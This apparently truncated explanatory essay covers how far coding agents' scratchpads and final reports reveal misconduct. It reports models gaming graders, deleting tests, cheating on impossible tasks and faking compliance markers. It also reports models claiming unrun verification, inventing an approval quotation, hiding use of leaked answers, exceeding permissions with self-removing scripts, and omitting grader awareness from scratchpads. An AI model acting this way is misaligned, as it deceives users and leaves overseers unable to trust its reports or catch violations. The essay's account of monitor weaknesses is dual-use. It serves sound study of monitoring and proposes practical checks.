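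If a mention raises the average reward by 0.2, this comes to about 0.002 when *m* is 1% and 0.05 when *m* is 50%, about 25 times as much. If mentioning the influence makes no difference to the reward, the result is zero, however strongly the influence affects the answer. The study's results broadly fit this. After training, the model tended to name an attribute modestly more often if naming it had correlated with correct answers before training, and modestly less often if it had correlated with wrong ones.

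The same reasoning applies to a coding agent. If a thought about the grader already affects the output without being written down, rewarding only the result gives the model no incentive to write it down. The later counts in Claude Mythos 5 also support this explanation. Most of its grader awareness was nominal, meaning that it only registered that a grader existed. The model wrote down almost none of this, though it had no obvious reason to hide it.

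The loan study used one small model, and earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. But the model also rarely cited more acceptable attributes, such as education or occupation, when those determined the decision.

### Training pressure

Developers have a good reason to read scratchpads during training, because it helps them catch cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitor one of the company's most capable models as it learned to code. For two widespread ways of cheating the tests, the monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the scratchpad, with slightly more false alarms.

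Baker and colleagues tried lowering a less advanced model's reward whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than before. With more, it learned to write harmless-looking text while still cheating at a significant rate. In terms of the formula, mentioning cheating now lowered the reward, so R₁ − R₀ was negative and training removed the mention. The model could keep cheating because it didn't need to write down its plan. The researchers recommend against applying strong training pressure to the scratchpad, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable.

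Anthropic also aims to keep graders away from scratchpads, but during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's scratchpad. Anthropic said this affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases the code included preference models, which score a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

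Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason without writing or to keep information out of its text. An exposed scratchpad doesn't necessarily teach a model to leave things out. A rule that checks a spreadsheet's format may give the same reward whatever the scratchpad contains, while a preference model is more likely to mark down a scratchpad that discusses how to fool it.

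Claude Mythos Preview could also have inherited a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if no grader had ever seen its scratchpad. Early in training, it learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models far enough back had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two precedents for this error. One was an error with Claude Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the other was exposure in Claude Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. The post argues that someone inspecting the grader's input for 100 random episodes would probably have found the later, larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of drawing 100 unaffected ones is about 0.02%.

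Anthropic has since found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of the share of episodes in which models trained on exposed scratchpads. Of the models listed, Claude Mythos Preview has the highest share, at 5.1%, followed by Claude Mythos 5 at 2.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.4%. The shares for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much lower, at 0.27% and 0.2%. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% in April, perhaps because the two estimates count different things. thezvi reports that Anthropic now believes exposure substantially reduced the monitorability of Claude Mythos Preview, meaning how well an overseer can detect or predict its behaviour from what it writes and does. But Anthropic saw no evidence that the written reasoning had become a less faithful account of the model's real reasons.

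Accidental exposure of the scratchpad can't fully explain unwritten thoughts about graders. Only 0.27% of episodes exposed Claude Opus 4.8's scratchpad, but Anthropic's monitor found unverbalised grader awareness in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also guesses that accidental exposure isn't the main cause. He thinks Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Claude models don't clearly separate the scratchpad from the answer. If so, training that improves the answer would also tidy up the scratchpad. Greenblatt expects this pressure to mainly affect what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, rather than what it can work out without writing. A model mostly doesn't need to write down its thoughts about a grader, so these would be among the first to disappear from the scratchpad.

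Training can also change the misbehaviour itself. For the system card, Anthropic took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had two versions of the model continue them. One had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The other was the finished model, which post-training had turned into an assistant. The finished model was more likely to cheat on the task and to go beyond what the user had asked, but modestly less likely to deceive or conceal.

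This is some evidence against the idea that post-training taught Claude Mythos Preview to be generally secretive. But the experiment could detect concealment only if it appeared in the continuation, so a model that cheated without writing about the grader would have counted as cheating but not as concealing. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the pretrained version was continuing text by a model that might already have been misbehaving subtly.

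### Withholding

To withhold a thought from its scratchpad, a model must in some way represent a reader, judge that the thought would look bad, and leave it out for that reason. Claude Mythos Preview often didn't do this. It wrote openly about disguising a leaked answer and about its own "sneaky" workaround. A model that consistently treated its scratchpad as something an overseer would read would have had more reason to leave out those remarks than a passing thought about grading.

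A result described in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* suggests covert behaviour, but not withholding from the scratchpad. When a transcript already contained small actions that compromised research, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview continued them in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued them, its outputs were much more likely than those of the other models to be unfaithful to its written reasoning. The scratchpad contained what the model concealed from its output, whereas in the grader episodes the content is missing from the scratchpad itself.

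In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its scratchpad that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

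So a recent model can repeat a claim in its scratchpad that its behaviour seems to contradict. It may have written the claim for a reader. It may also have been giving itself a reason to continue, much as the loan model found reasons to reject Americans. A written excuse can affect later steps even if no one else reads it.

Researchers could test withholding directly by changing what a model believes about who reads its scratchpad. One copy would learn that graders read it, and another would learn that nobody does, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. If the second copy wrote about the grader much more often on the same tasks, while the activation readings stayed about the same, that would be good evidence of withholding. Anthropic doesn't report such a test for the two episodes.

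### What the two episodes leave undecided

Routine omission is the best-supported explanation overall. It appears in several models, including one whose training put no pressure on the wording of its reasoning, and models leave out harmless content as well as embarrassing content. Brevity explains how a thought about a grader could affect the next action without being written down, and training pressure probably makes the omissions more common. Withholding has the least evidence, though nobody has ruled it out.

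The two episodes fit all four explanations. In the macro episode, the idea that a false marker might satisfy a checker is simple enough that the model didn't need to write it down. The task also appears to have involved office files, and the verbaliser described the solution as avoiding the graphical interface. Graders had access to scratchpads in some office tasks and some tasks that use a graphical interface, so training pressure may have acted on tasks very like this one. Anthropic doesn't report whether this grader had that access.

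The deleted-test episode happened during a coding task, and ordinary coding isn't one of the three affected areas. Exposure could explain why the scratchpad leaves out the grader there only if a habit learned on office work had spread to software. The model's written justification for deleting the file could equally be a cover story for a reader or the kind of plausible argument the loan model produced, because the transcript looks the same in both cases.

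Rerunning the tasks could help explain why the model doesn't mention the grader. Researchers could compare copies of the model from before and after it trained in the affected environments, or ask it to consider in writing how someone will check its work. If it wrote freely about the grader when asked, that would suggest it had left the grader out by habit. If it still didn't mention the grader while its activations indicated that it was representing one, habit would be a less convincing explanation.

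### Where written reasoning still matters

What the model writes in its scratchpad still affects what it does. Anthropic studied real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. The model was generally less likely to take that step when it deliberated in its scratchpad first. Anthropic thinks deliberation makes the risks more salient to the model.

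Steering gave similar results. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed led the model to deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Both experiments fit the idea that a model is more likely to take a risk into account if it writes about it. But steering doesn't prove that the writing prevented the damage, because a direction for caution could separately increase deliberation and reduce destructive actions.

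Hard tasks still tend to need written steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better on software tasks when it could reason for longer. The maths problems it could solve half the time were much longer with a scratchpad than without one. Paraphrasing its reasoning didn't make it worse at solving maths problems, so the reasoning seems to have been in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a private code.

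The scratchpad protects overseers mainly against complicated plans. A model planning an elaborate deception would probably need to write parts of it down, but noticing that a checker looks for a certain string takes hardly any reasoning. The protection also weakens as models get better at reasoning without text, because fewer plans need to be written down.

### Monitorability at the end of 2026

Several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties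 are weakening faster than they anticipated. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

The two trends affect different explanations for why the scratchpad leaves the grader out. As models solve more problems silently, brevity can explain more of what is missing, because thoughts that once took several written steps may now take none. Better control over the scratchpad means that a model could withhold something if it were inclined to. Following an instruction to leave something out is not evidence of that inclination, but it makes it less safe to assume that a model couldn't withhold things.

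Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, fixing leaks such as Anthropic's can stop training from teaching models to leave things out, but a stronger pretrained model will still be able to do more reasoning without a scratchpad.

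### Training models to disclose

Developers can also train models to write down what they would otherwise omit. Turpin and colleagues tested one method, verbalisation fine-tuning, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They first trained a model to acknowledge in its scratchpad when a cue in the prompt influenced its answer. They then put it through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following misleading cues.

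The share of cue-influenced answers that acknowledged the cue rose from 8% to 43% after the fine-tuning and to 94% after the reinforcement learning. By the end, 6% of the model's responses were reward hacks that its scratchpad didn't reveal, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. We would expect this from the formula for mentions, because later training can reinforce acknowledgements once they are reasonably common.

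The method makes reward hacking visible but doesn't stop it. The researchers knew which cues they had planted, so they could tell when the model didn't acknowledge one. A coding agent's beliefs about its grader are much harder to list beforehand.

A model can be trained to confess without training its scratchpad. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model give its answer as usual and then, on request, write a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. If it had, the model would have had an incentive to stay silent. When the model had lied or left out a failing in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. But a confession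 comes after the act, and a model can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as a fault.

Anthropic used a related approach on Claude Mythos Preview after early internal users saw it exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts. In some new training environments, the transcript began with the misbehaviour, and the model had to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Anthropic gave no reward for completing the underlying task in these environments, because such a reward could have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic doesn't report how much this part of the training improved disclosure.

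Training of this kind can backfire if developers make a mistake with the data. In supervised training, a model learns from example text by minimising a sum of the form

L = −Σ wₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability it gives to each token of the example and wₜ is that token's weight. To teach only the admission, the tokens of the misbehaviour should have a weight of 0 and those of the admission a weight of 1. According to the August report quoted by thezvi, a bug in a dataset for an early stage of Claude Mythos 5 gave everything the model had supposedly written a weight of 1. The model therefore learned to misbehave as well as to report it. It became about twice as likely as Claude Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to go along with harmful text already placed in its own turn. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the dataset was introduced.

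Disclosure training works best when the trainer can check the answer. A grader can use a command log to check whether a model deleted a test, then reward an honest admission and penalise a false denial. No comparable record shows whether the model was thinking about its grader at the time. Grading its answers against NLA descriptions would teach the model to repeat the verbaliser's mistakes, and rewarding every mention of a grader would teach it to mention one whether or not it had thought about one.

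## What a clean scratchpad and report tell the user of a coding agent

When a coding agent's scratchpad and final report show no sign of a problem, how reassured the user should be depends on how often such agents misbehave and how often their text reveals it when they do. Developers and outside testers have measured parts of both. The rates of misconduct they report range from under 0.1% to more than a third, depending on the task.

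Most users can't read the raw scratchpad, so they rely mainly on the final report. If the thinking field they see is empty, the scratchpad is missing, and they can't tell whether it was clean.

### How honest final reports are

Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of "code summary honesty". The model receives a transcript of coding work in which something has clearly gone wrong. Tests may still fail, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision without the user's agreement. A user then asks for a status report or a description of the change, sometimes after praising the work. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failure. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user in its summary, because these seemed more likely to lead another model to do the same.

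Earlier Claude models often gave dishonest summaries, some more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog's guide to the card, reports rates of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Claude Mythos 5.

These rates apply only to runs that contain a failure, so the value of a clean report also depends on how many runs fail. Suppose a fifth of all runs contain such a failure (an invented figure) and successful runs always produce clean reports. A clean report would then hide a failure 14% of the time at Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate and about 1% of the time at Claude Mythos 5's.

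The test is easier than real work in some ways, because its transcripts are shorter than those with similar failures in ordinary use and the failures are in plain view. It therefore measures whether a model reports a failure it can see, not whether it would look for one. Anthropic expects the comparison between models to hold in real use, which is a weaker claim than expecting the 4.6% to hold.

Real sessions show more of the second kind of failure. Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 16 of the 886 uses, or 1.8%, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41 it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in three it invented important details.

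In one of the 16 cases, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model checked the code without running it, then wrote that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the report immediately and it failed. Anthropic classifies this as a skipped check, not a fabrication, and the model may have been using the phrase loosely. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because the model's summary described a test that hadn't happened.

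In a more serious case, the model was monitoring a new release of a production system and reported that it looked healthy, with "no error signal at all". The model had searched for only one type of error, and about 77,000 errors had built up under other names.

The model also overclaimed in a session that Anthropic presents as typical of the model's everyday work. It told an engineer that a code change was "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run. The engineer had to push the model to run the final version.

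Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a much lower figure: a classifier flagged 0.18% of training episodes because the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On the same environments, it flagged 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models. The classifier deliberately flags only clear contradictions, whereas the search of everyday sessions that found 1.8% also counted careless claims, so the tenfold gap doesn't mean that the newer model is ten times as honest.

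Activations can help show whether a false report was an honest mistake. An early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two strategies and wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anyone who knew that the model couldn't run code in that session could tell this was false without looking at its activations. The NLA's descriptions of those activations included "never actually ran it in the session". If the descriptions are right, the model represented its claim as invented while making it, so the claim wasn't an honest mistake.

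Even a truthful report can be easy to misread. In another test, Anthropic gave models data-analysis code with planted flaws, and Claude Mythos 5 noticed every one. One script counted missing ages as zero. Mythos 5 kept that method and told the user that the zeros lowered the averages, but it called the method a "convention", so a user skimming the report could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change.

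### The reference solution in the Git history

In the June card episode described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 followed a reference solution from its repository's Git history (the record of past changes to the code) and left this out of its final report. In its scratchpad, it defended a copied name as "reasonably concise".

The agent broke no rule by consulting the history, since the task didn't forbid it and programmers do this all the time. The fault is in the report, which let the reader assume that the agent had worked out the solution itself. If a reviewer later found that the code matched the reference, the match would look like independent confirmation, even though the agent had copied the code.

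The model wrote in its scratchpad that it was using the reference, so a monitor with access to the scratchpad could have caught this, but a user who saw only the final report would have missed it. For most users, then, information in the scratchpad that the report omits matters as much as anything hidden in the activations.

Anthropic later tested this kind of omission directly. It gave models coding tasks whose solution was already in the working environment, such as in a newer release of the same package or in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Claude Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic charts this rate both for all runs and for only the runs in which the model found the answer, and its text doesn't make clear which rate is 70.1%. If it is the rate for all runs, the rate for runs in which the model found the answer must be at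 least as high. The sample was small, and several of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

This can matter in an ordinary repository too. Whoever reversed an earlier fix may have had a good reason, such as a fault the fix caused elsewhere. A user who doesn't know that the agent restored the fix has no reason to ask why it was reversed.

In a related test on Anthropic's internal systems, models came across data that they had sometimes been explicitly told not to use. Claude Mythos 5 was better than most earlier models at mentioning this unprompted. But even when the system prompt asked it to report leaked information, it didn't in around 25% of the episodes in which it had seen some. Describing the use of such data as "cheating" made all the models less likely to mention it in their final explanation. When a follow-up message asked them directly, they admitted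 it in the vast majority of cases. So a report that doesn't mention such data is much weaker evidence than the model's answer to a direct question.

### How often agents cheat on coding tasks

Cheating rates depend heavily on whether the agent has an honest way to succeed. On coding problems that are impossible to solve legitimately, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the April system card. These figures are a serious concern for a user whose request can't be met as written, but they are weak evidence about ordinary tasks, which an agent can usually complete honestly.

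In training, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes across a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On environments shared by the most recent models, a judge flagged 20% to 28% of episodes because the model had looked outside the task's materials for answers or hidden tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic notes that whether such a search is wrong often depends on context.

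OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its testers couldn't reliably measure its ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, wanted to estimate the model's time horizon. If a model's time horizon is one hour, it completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

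METR estimated a time horizon of around 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the estimate depends heavily on detecting the cheating, since an evaluator who accepted every passing result would have arrived at a time horizon more than twenty times as long as one who counted the cheating runs as failures.

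OpenAI's system card also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reports. METR saw the model's raw scratchpad and received reports of incidents inside OpenAI, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI caught it, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR adds that it could become more worried about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

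A clean record is hard to interpret because better behaviour and better concealment would both produce one. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be a small example of the difficulty. Anthropic released it to all users on 9 November 2026, and testers reported that it communicated more clearly than earlier versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In an unfinished benchmark that plants opportunities for agents to cheat, peralice found an average cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was close to zero in all but two environments.

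At first, the flagged runs looked like grader mistakes because the model's account of its work was so convincing. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. Someone looking for cheating nearly accepted the false account, and an ordinary user would be even less likely to notice the discrepancy.

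| Model | What the testers counted | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a warning |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Cheating | Tasks with planted opportunities | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | Tasks with planted opportunities | About 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Summaries that omit a visible failure | Transcripts containing failures | 4.6% |
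| Claude Mythos 5 | Work reported as done or verified when it wasn't | 886 everyday sessions | 1.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Final reports that contradict the model's actions | Training episodes | 0.18% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cheating that earned reward | Coding environments in training | About 0.06% |

The everyday sessions are closest to what a user would experience, though they come from one company's staff and a single model. The rates at the top are more relevant when an agent is stuck or has an easy shortcut.

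### Working out what a clean result is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a clean scratchpad should change a user's mind. Let *v* be the share of runs that contain a violation, *s* the share of violations that a scratchpad monitor flags, and *f* the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The chance that a run contains a violation even though the monitor found nothing is

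P(violation | clean) = v(1 − s) / [v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs, or 200, contain a violation. The table compares two monitors that each wrongly flag 2% of the good runs. One flags 60% of the violations and the other flags only 10%, perhaps because the model no longer writes down what it is doing.

| Out of 10,000 runs | Monitor flags 60% | Monitor flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
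| Violations it flags | 120 | 20 |
| Violations it misses | 80 | 180 |
| Good runs it flags | 196 | 196 |
| Good runs it passes | 9,604 | 9,604 |
| Risk after a clean result | 80 / 9,684 ≈ 0.8% | 180 / 9,784 ≈ 1.8% |
| Risk after an alarm | 120 / 316 ≈ 38% | 20 / 216 ≈ 9% |

A clean result cuts the risk from 2% to about 0.8% with the better monitor, but only to about 1.8% with the worse one. In both cases more than 98% of clean runs are good, so a user could go a long time without noticing that the monitor had become almost useless.

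How often the agent commits violations matters at least as much as how good the monitor is. If the agent faced a tempting shortcut and 20% of runs contained a violation, a clean result would still leave about a 9% risk of a violation with the better monitor and 19% with the worse one. If only 0.1% of runs contained a violation, the risk would be below 0.1% with either. So a clean scratchpad deserves more trust after a routine task than after one the agent might have found impossible, even if the text looks the same.

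Nobody has measured *s* for the kind of thought the April card describes. The 95% detection rate that OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 was for two widespread ways of cheating, and the monitor could read the agent's actions as well as its scratchpad. Such a monitor might still catch a violation when the agent's thoughts about a grader are unwritten. The deleted test and the false marker were both visible in the agent's commands and code. Detection suffers most when each action looks ordinary and only the reason for it is suspicious, as when an agent picks a slightly worse answer to avoid attention.

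False alarms can also make a clean result uninformative. In Anthropic's September data, Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, though the prompts hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't think most of these mentions led to gaming, so a monitor that flagged every mention would flag many good runs. If it flagged good and bad runs equally often, *s* and *f* would be equal, and a clean result wouldn't change the estimated risk.

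A clean final report may add little assurance to a clean scratchpad, because the same model writes both. Suppose the report discloses half of all violations. If disclosure were independent of the scratchpad's contents, a clean report would cut the remaining 0.8% risk to about 0.4%. If the report omits the same violations as the scratchpad, the risk stays at 0.8%. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and no published test measures how often the same violations are missing from both.

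### Rare events and undetected ones

There are good reasons not to assume that a clean scratchpad and report hide a cover-up. The reported cover-ups were very rare, came mostly from earlier versions of the model and were aimed at completing the user's task. Anthropic also found little grader awareness when its staff used Claude Mythos 5 for coding.

Some of the newer behaviour is also more open. During a capability test, Claude Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed, so it added a script that would grant the permission and then remove itself. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had used a similar self-removing workaround, but this time the model described the script in its final message. Anthropic found no case in which Claude Mythos 5 hid such a script from the user.

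Low rates are less reassuring when an agent runs very often. If a behavior occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance is 63% over 10,000 runs, and a million runs would produce about 100 cases.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The share of coding runs affected could be higher, because a long run may contain hundreds of completions if each is one response from the model. If cases were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of runs with 200 completions each. The real share is probably lower than 2%, because 0.01% is an upper limit and an agent that tries one workaround is likely to try another in the same run.

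These rates count only detected cases. A strict classifier has few false alarms because it doesn't flag doubtful cases, so its 0.18% rate is probably too low. If it caught one false report in four, the true rate would be about 0.7%. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Claude Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment.

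Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured rates could be too low or too high for real use.

### Where the difference matters

In the invented example, the worse monitor lets through about ten more violations per 1,000 clean runs. Fixing them would cost about $1,000 at $100 each, which may be less than the cost of a better monitor, but about $1 million at $100,000 each.

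The difference matters least when a failure shows up quickly and is easy to reverse. The rebuilt revenue report failed the first time the user ran it, so the false claim of verification left the user with one failed run and some annoyance. The same goes for a prototype, a page layout or a script that someone will use once while watching the output.

The report's accuracy matters much more when the report is the only sign that a check took place. Anthropic found in its monitoring that Claude Mythos 5 made up a verification when it couldn't find a software package's published checksum, which lets a user confirm that a file is genuine. The package could install and run normally with or without the check. An error handler that runs only during an outage, a backup that nobody has restored, or an access rule that lets in too many people can stay broken for months after a reassuring report.

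Data analysis has the same weakness, because a wrong number doesn't make the program crash. If an agent fits a model to leaked answers or misstates a setting in its own code, the result may look better than one obtained honestly. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same set of runs and differed only in how METR treated the cheating.

Permission records can also be false. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Fable 5.1 had to show that the user had approved a deletion, and it supplied a quotation the user had never written. If a company lets agents delete data or merge code based on such records, a false one can cause damage before anyone reads the final report.

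## Checking the code, and using a model as the reviewer

A user can check most of a coding agent's work by looking at the files, the tests and the command log, even if the agent's final report is inaccurate. Some of the most useful checks take seconds. Companies have a second model review the code, partly because people can't keep up with the volume. But a model reviewer misses defects too, and its account of its own reasons may be as incomplete as the coding agent's.

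### Checks that don't depend on the agent's account

The easiest check is to have a script list the name of every test when the agent starts and again when it finishes, and have a person ask about any name that has disappeared. A message that all tests passed looks the same after 39 tests as after 40, but comparing the lists would have revealed at once that `test_fast_scanner.py` was missing. The script runs in seconds, and a person spends a little time whenever an agent removes a test for a good reason.

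A test can also keep its name but check nothing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports such tests in released code for a well-known set of programming problems. The tests contained comparisons with the right answers but never ran them, so a program could return a wrong answer and still pass. A developer can find such tests by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail.

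A more thorough check is to take a clean copy of the repository, add only the agent's changes to the program itself, and run the original tests with their original settings. This restores every test that the agent deleted, edited or switched off. In the deleted-test episode, the broken test would have run and failed. The check requires one full run of the test suite, which can take hours in a large project. Someone also has to look at each failure, because a requested change to what the program does will rightly break some old tests.

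Developers can also hide some tests from the agent and run them at the end. These tests catch code that does little more than pass the visible ones. In Farrag's study, further examples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed, even after an audit against the strongest public tests. When models proposed repairs for buggy programs, 93.1% of the repairs passed the tests for the task, but only 85.1% did on the problems with the largest test suites. Those problems may differ in other ways, so better testing may not explain the whole gap.

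Of these checks, unseen tests take the most work because someone has to write them, and they stop being unseen once the agent reads them or their error messages. Having a model write them saves work, but Farrag cites research in which a model's own tests rejected correct programs.

These tests don't show whether the agent followed the task's rules, so each rule needs its own check. In the macro episode, a checker should have looked for macros rather than a statement that there were none. The rule was about how the model worked, so the finished file might look the same whether or not the model used macros. The checker would therefore need the script or the command log. Running the task where macros can't run would be stronger. Most such checks are short, but a rule like "keep the code simple" still needs someone's judgment.

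Finally, a user can try to reproduce what the agent claims, which is how the false claim about the revenue report was discovered. Anthropic describes another of those everyday sessions, in which Claude Mythos 5 was looking for flaws in a login credential store. It opened a test session to see whether two credentials with the same name could get mixed up, did nothing in it, and reported the mix-up as a finding. When the user asked for proof, the log of that test session contained no events.

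Reproducing a result can take as much computation as producing it did. For a long computation, a user may have to settle for rerunning a small part, or for confirming from the log that the original run took place.

| Check | Cost | False compliance marker | Deleted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the lists of tests | Seconds | Misses it | Catches it |
| Run the original tests in a clean copy | One full test run | Misses it if the tests check only the result | Catches it |
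| Keep some tests unseen | Writing and protecting the tests | Misses it if the tests check only the result | Catches the damage only if a test covers it |
| Check each rule separately | A short check for each rule | Catches it by finding macros in the script | Catches it by finding changed or missing test files |
| Reproduce the claimed result | Up to the cost of the original run | Catches it only with macros turned off | Misses it, because the five target tests did pass |

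These entries are inferred from how each check works, because Anthropic doesn't report trying the checks on the two transcripts. Only the separate check of each rule clearly catches both problems, and it is also one of the easiest to run. Reproducing a claim doesn't help when the report is true but leaves something out.

### Measuring how early the reward is available

Some shortcuts leave no trace in the files. For example, a model can find a leaked answer and submit it with a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a way to detect such shortcuts without reading activations or trusting the scratchpad. They reason that a shortcut is usually easier than the task, so a model that uses one could earn the reward after only a small part of its written reasoning.

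Their method, TRACE, takes a finished scratchpad and cuts it off at various points. At each cut, the researchers make the model answer immediately and grade the result. In maths problems they sample five answers and record the share that earns the reward. In coding problems they take one answer and record the share of tests it passes. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

TRACE = ∫₀¹ E[R(p)] dp

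Here *p* is the share of the scratchpad that the model keeps, and E[R(p)] is its average reward when it answers at that point. The next table applies this to two invented runs, using straight lines between the points.

| Run | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

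Both runs get full marks, and their scratchpads could be equally convincing. The researchers count any score above the model's average score before reinforcement learning as reward hacking.

The researchers tested this on small open-weight models they had trained on tasks with planted loopholes. In one maths setting, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, a faulty grader accepted any negative number. The coding problems either came with a solution in the prompt or had a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else".

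Wang and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of hacks that the method catches. A perfect detector scores 1. For a model that saw leaked answers for some problems but not others, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor, a much larger model that read the scratchpads. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. The monitor did so badly on code because the scratchpads contained convincing justifications for the copied solutions.

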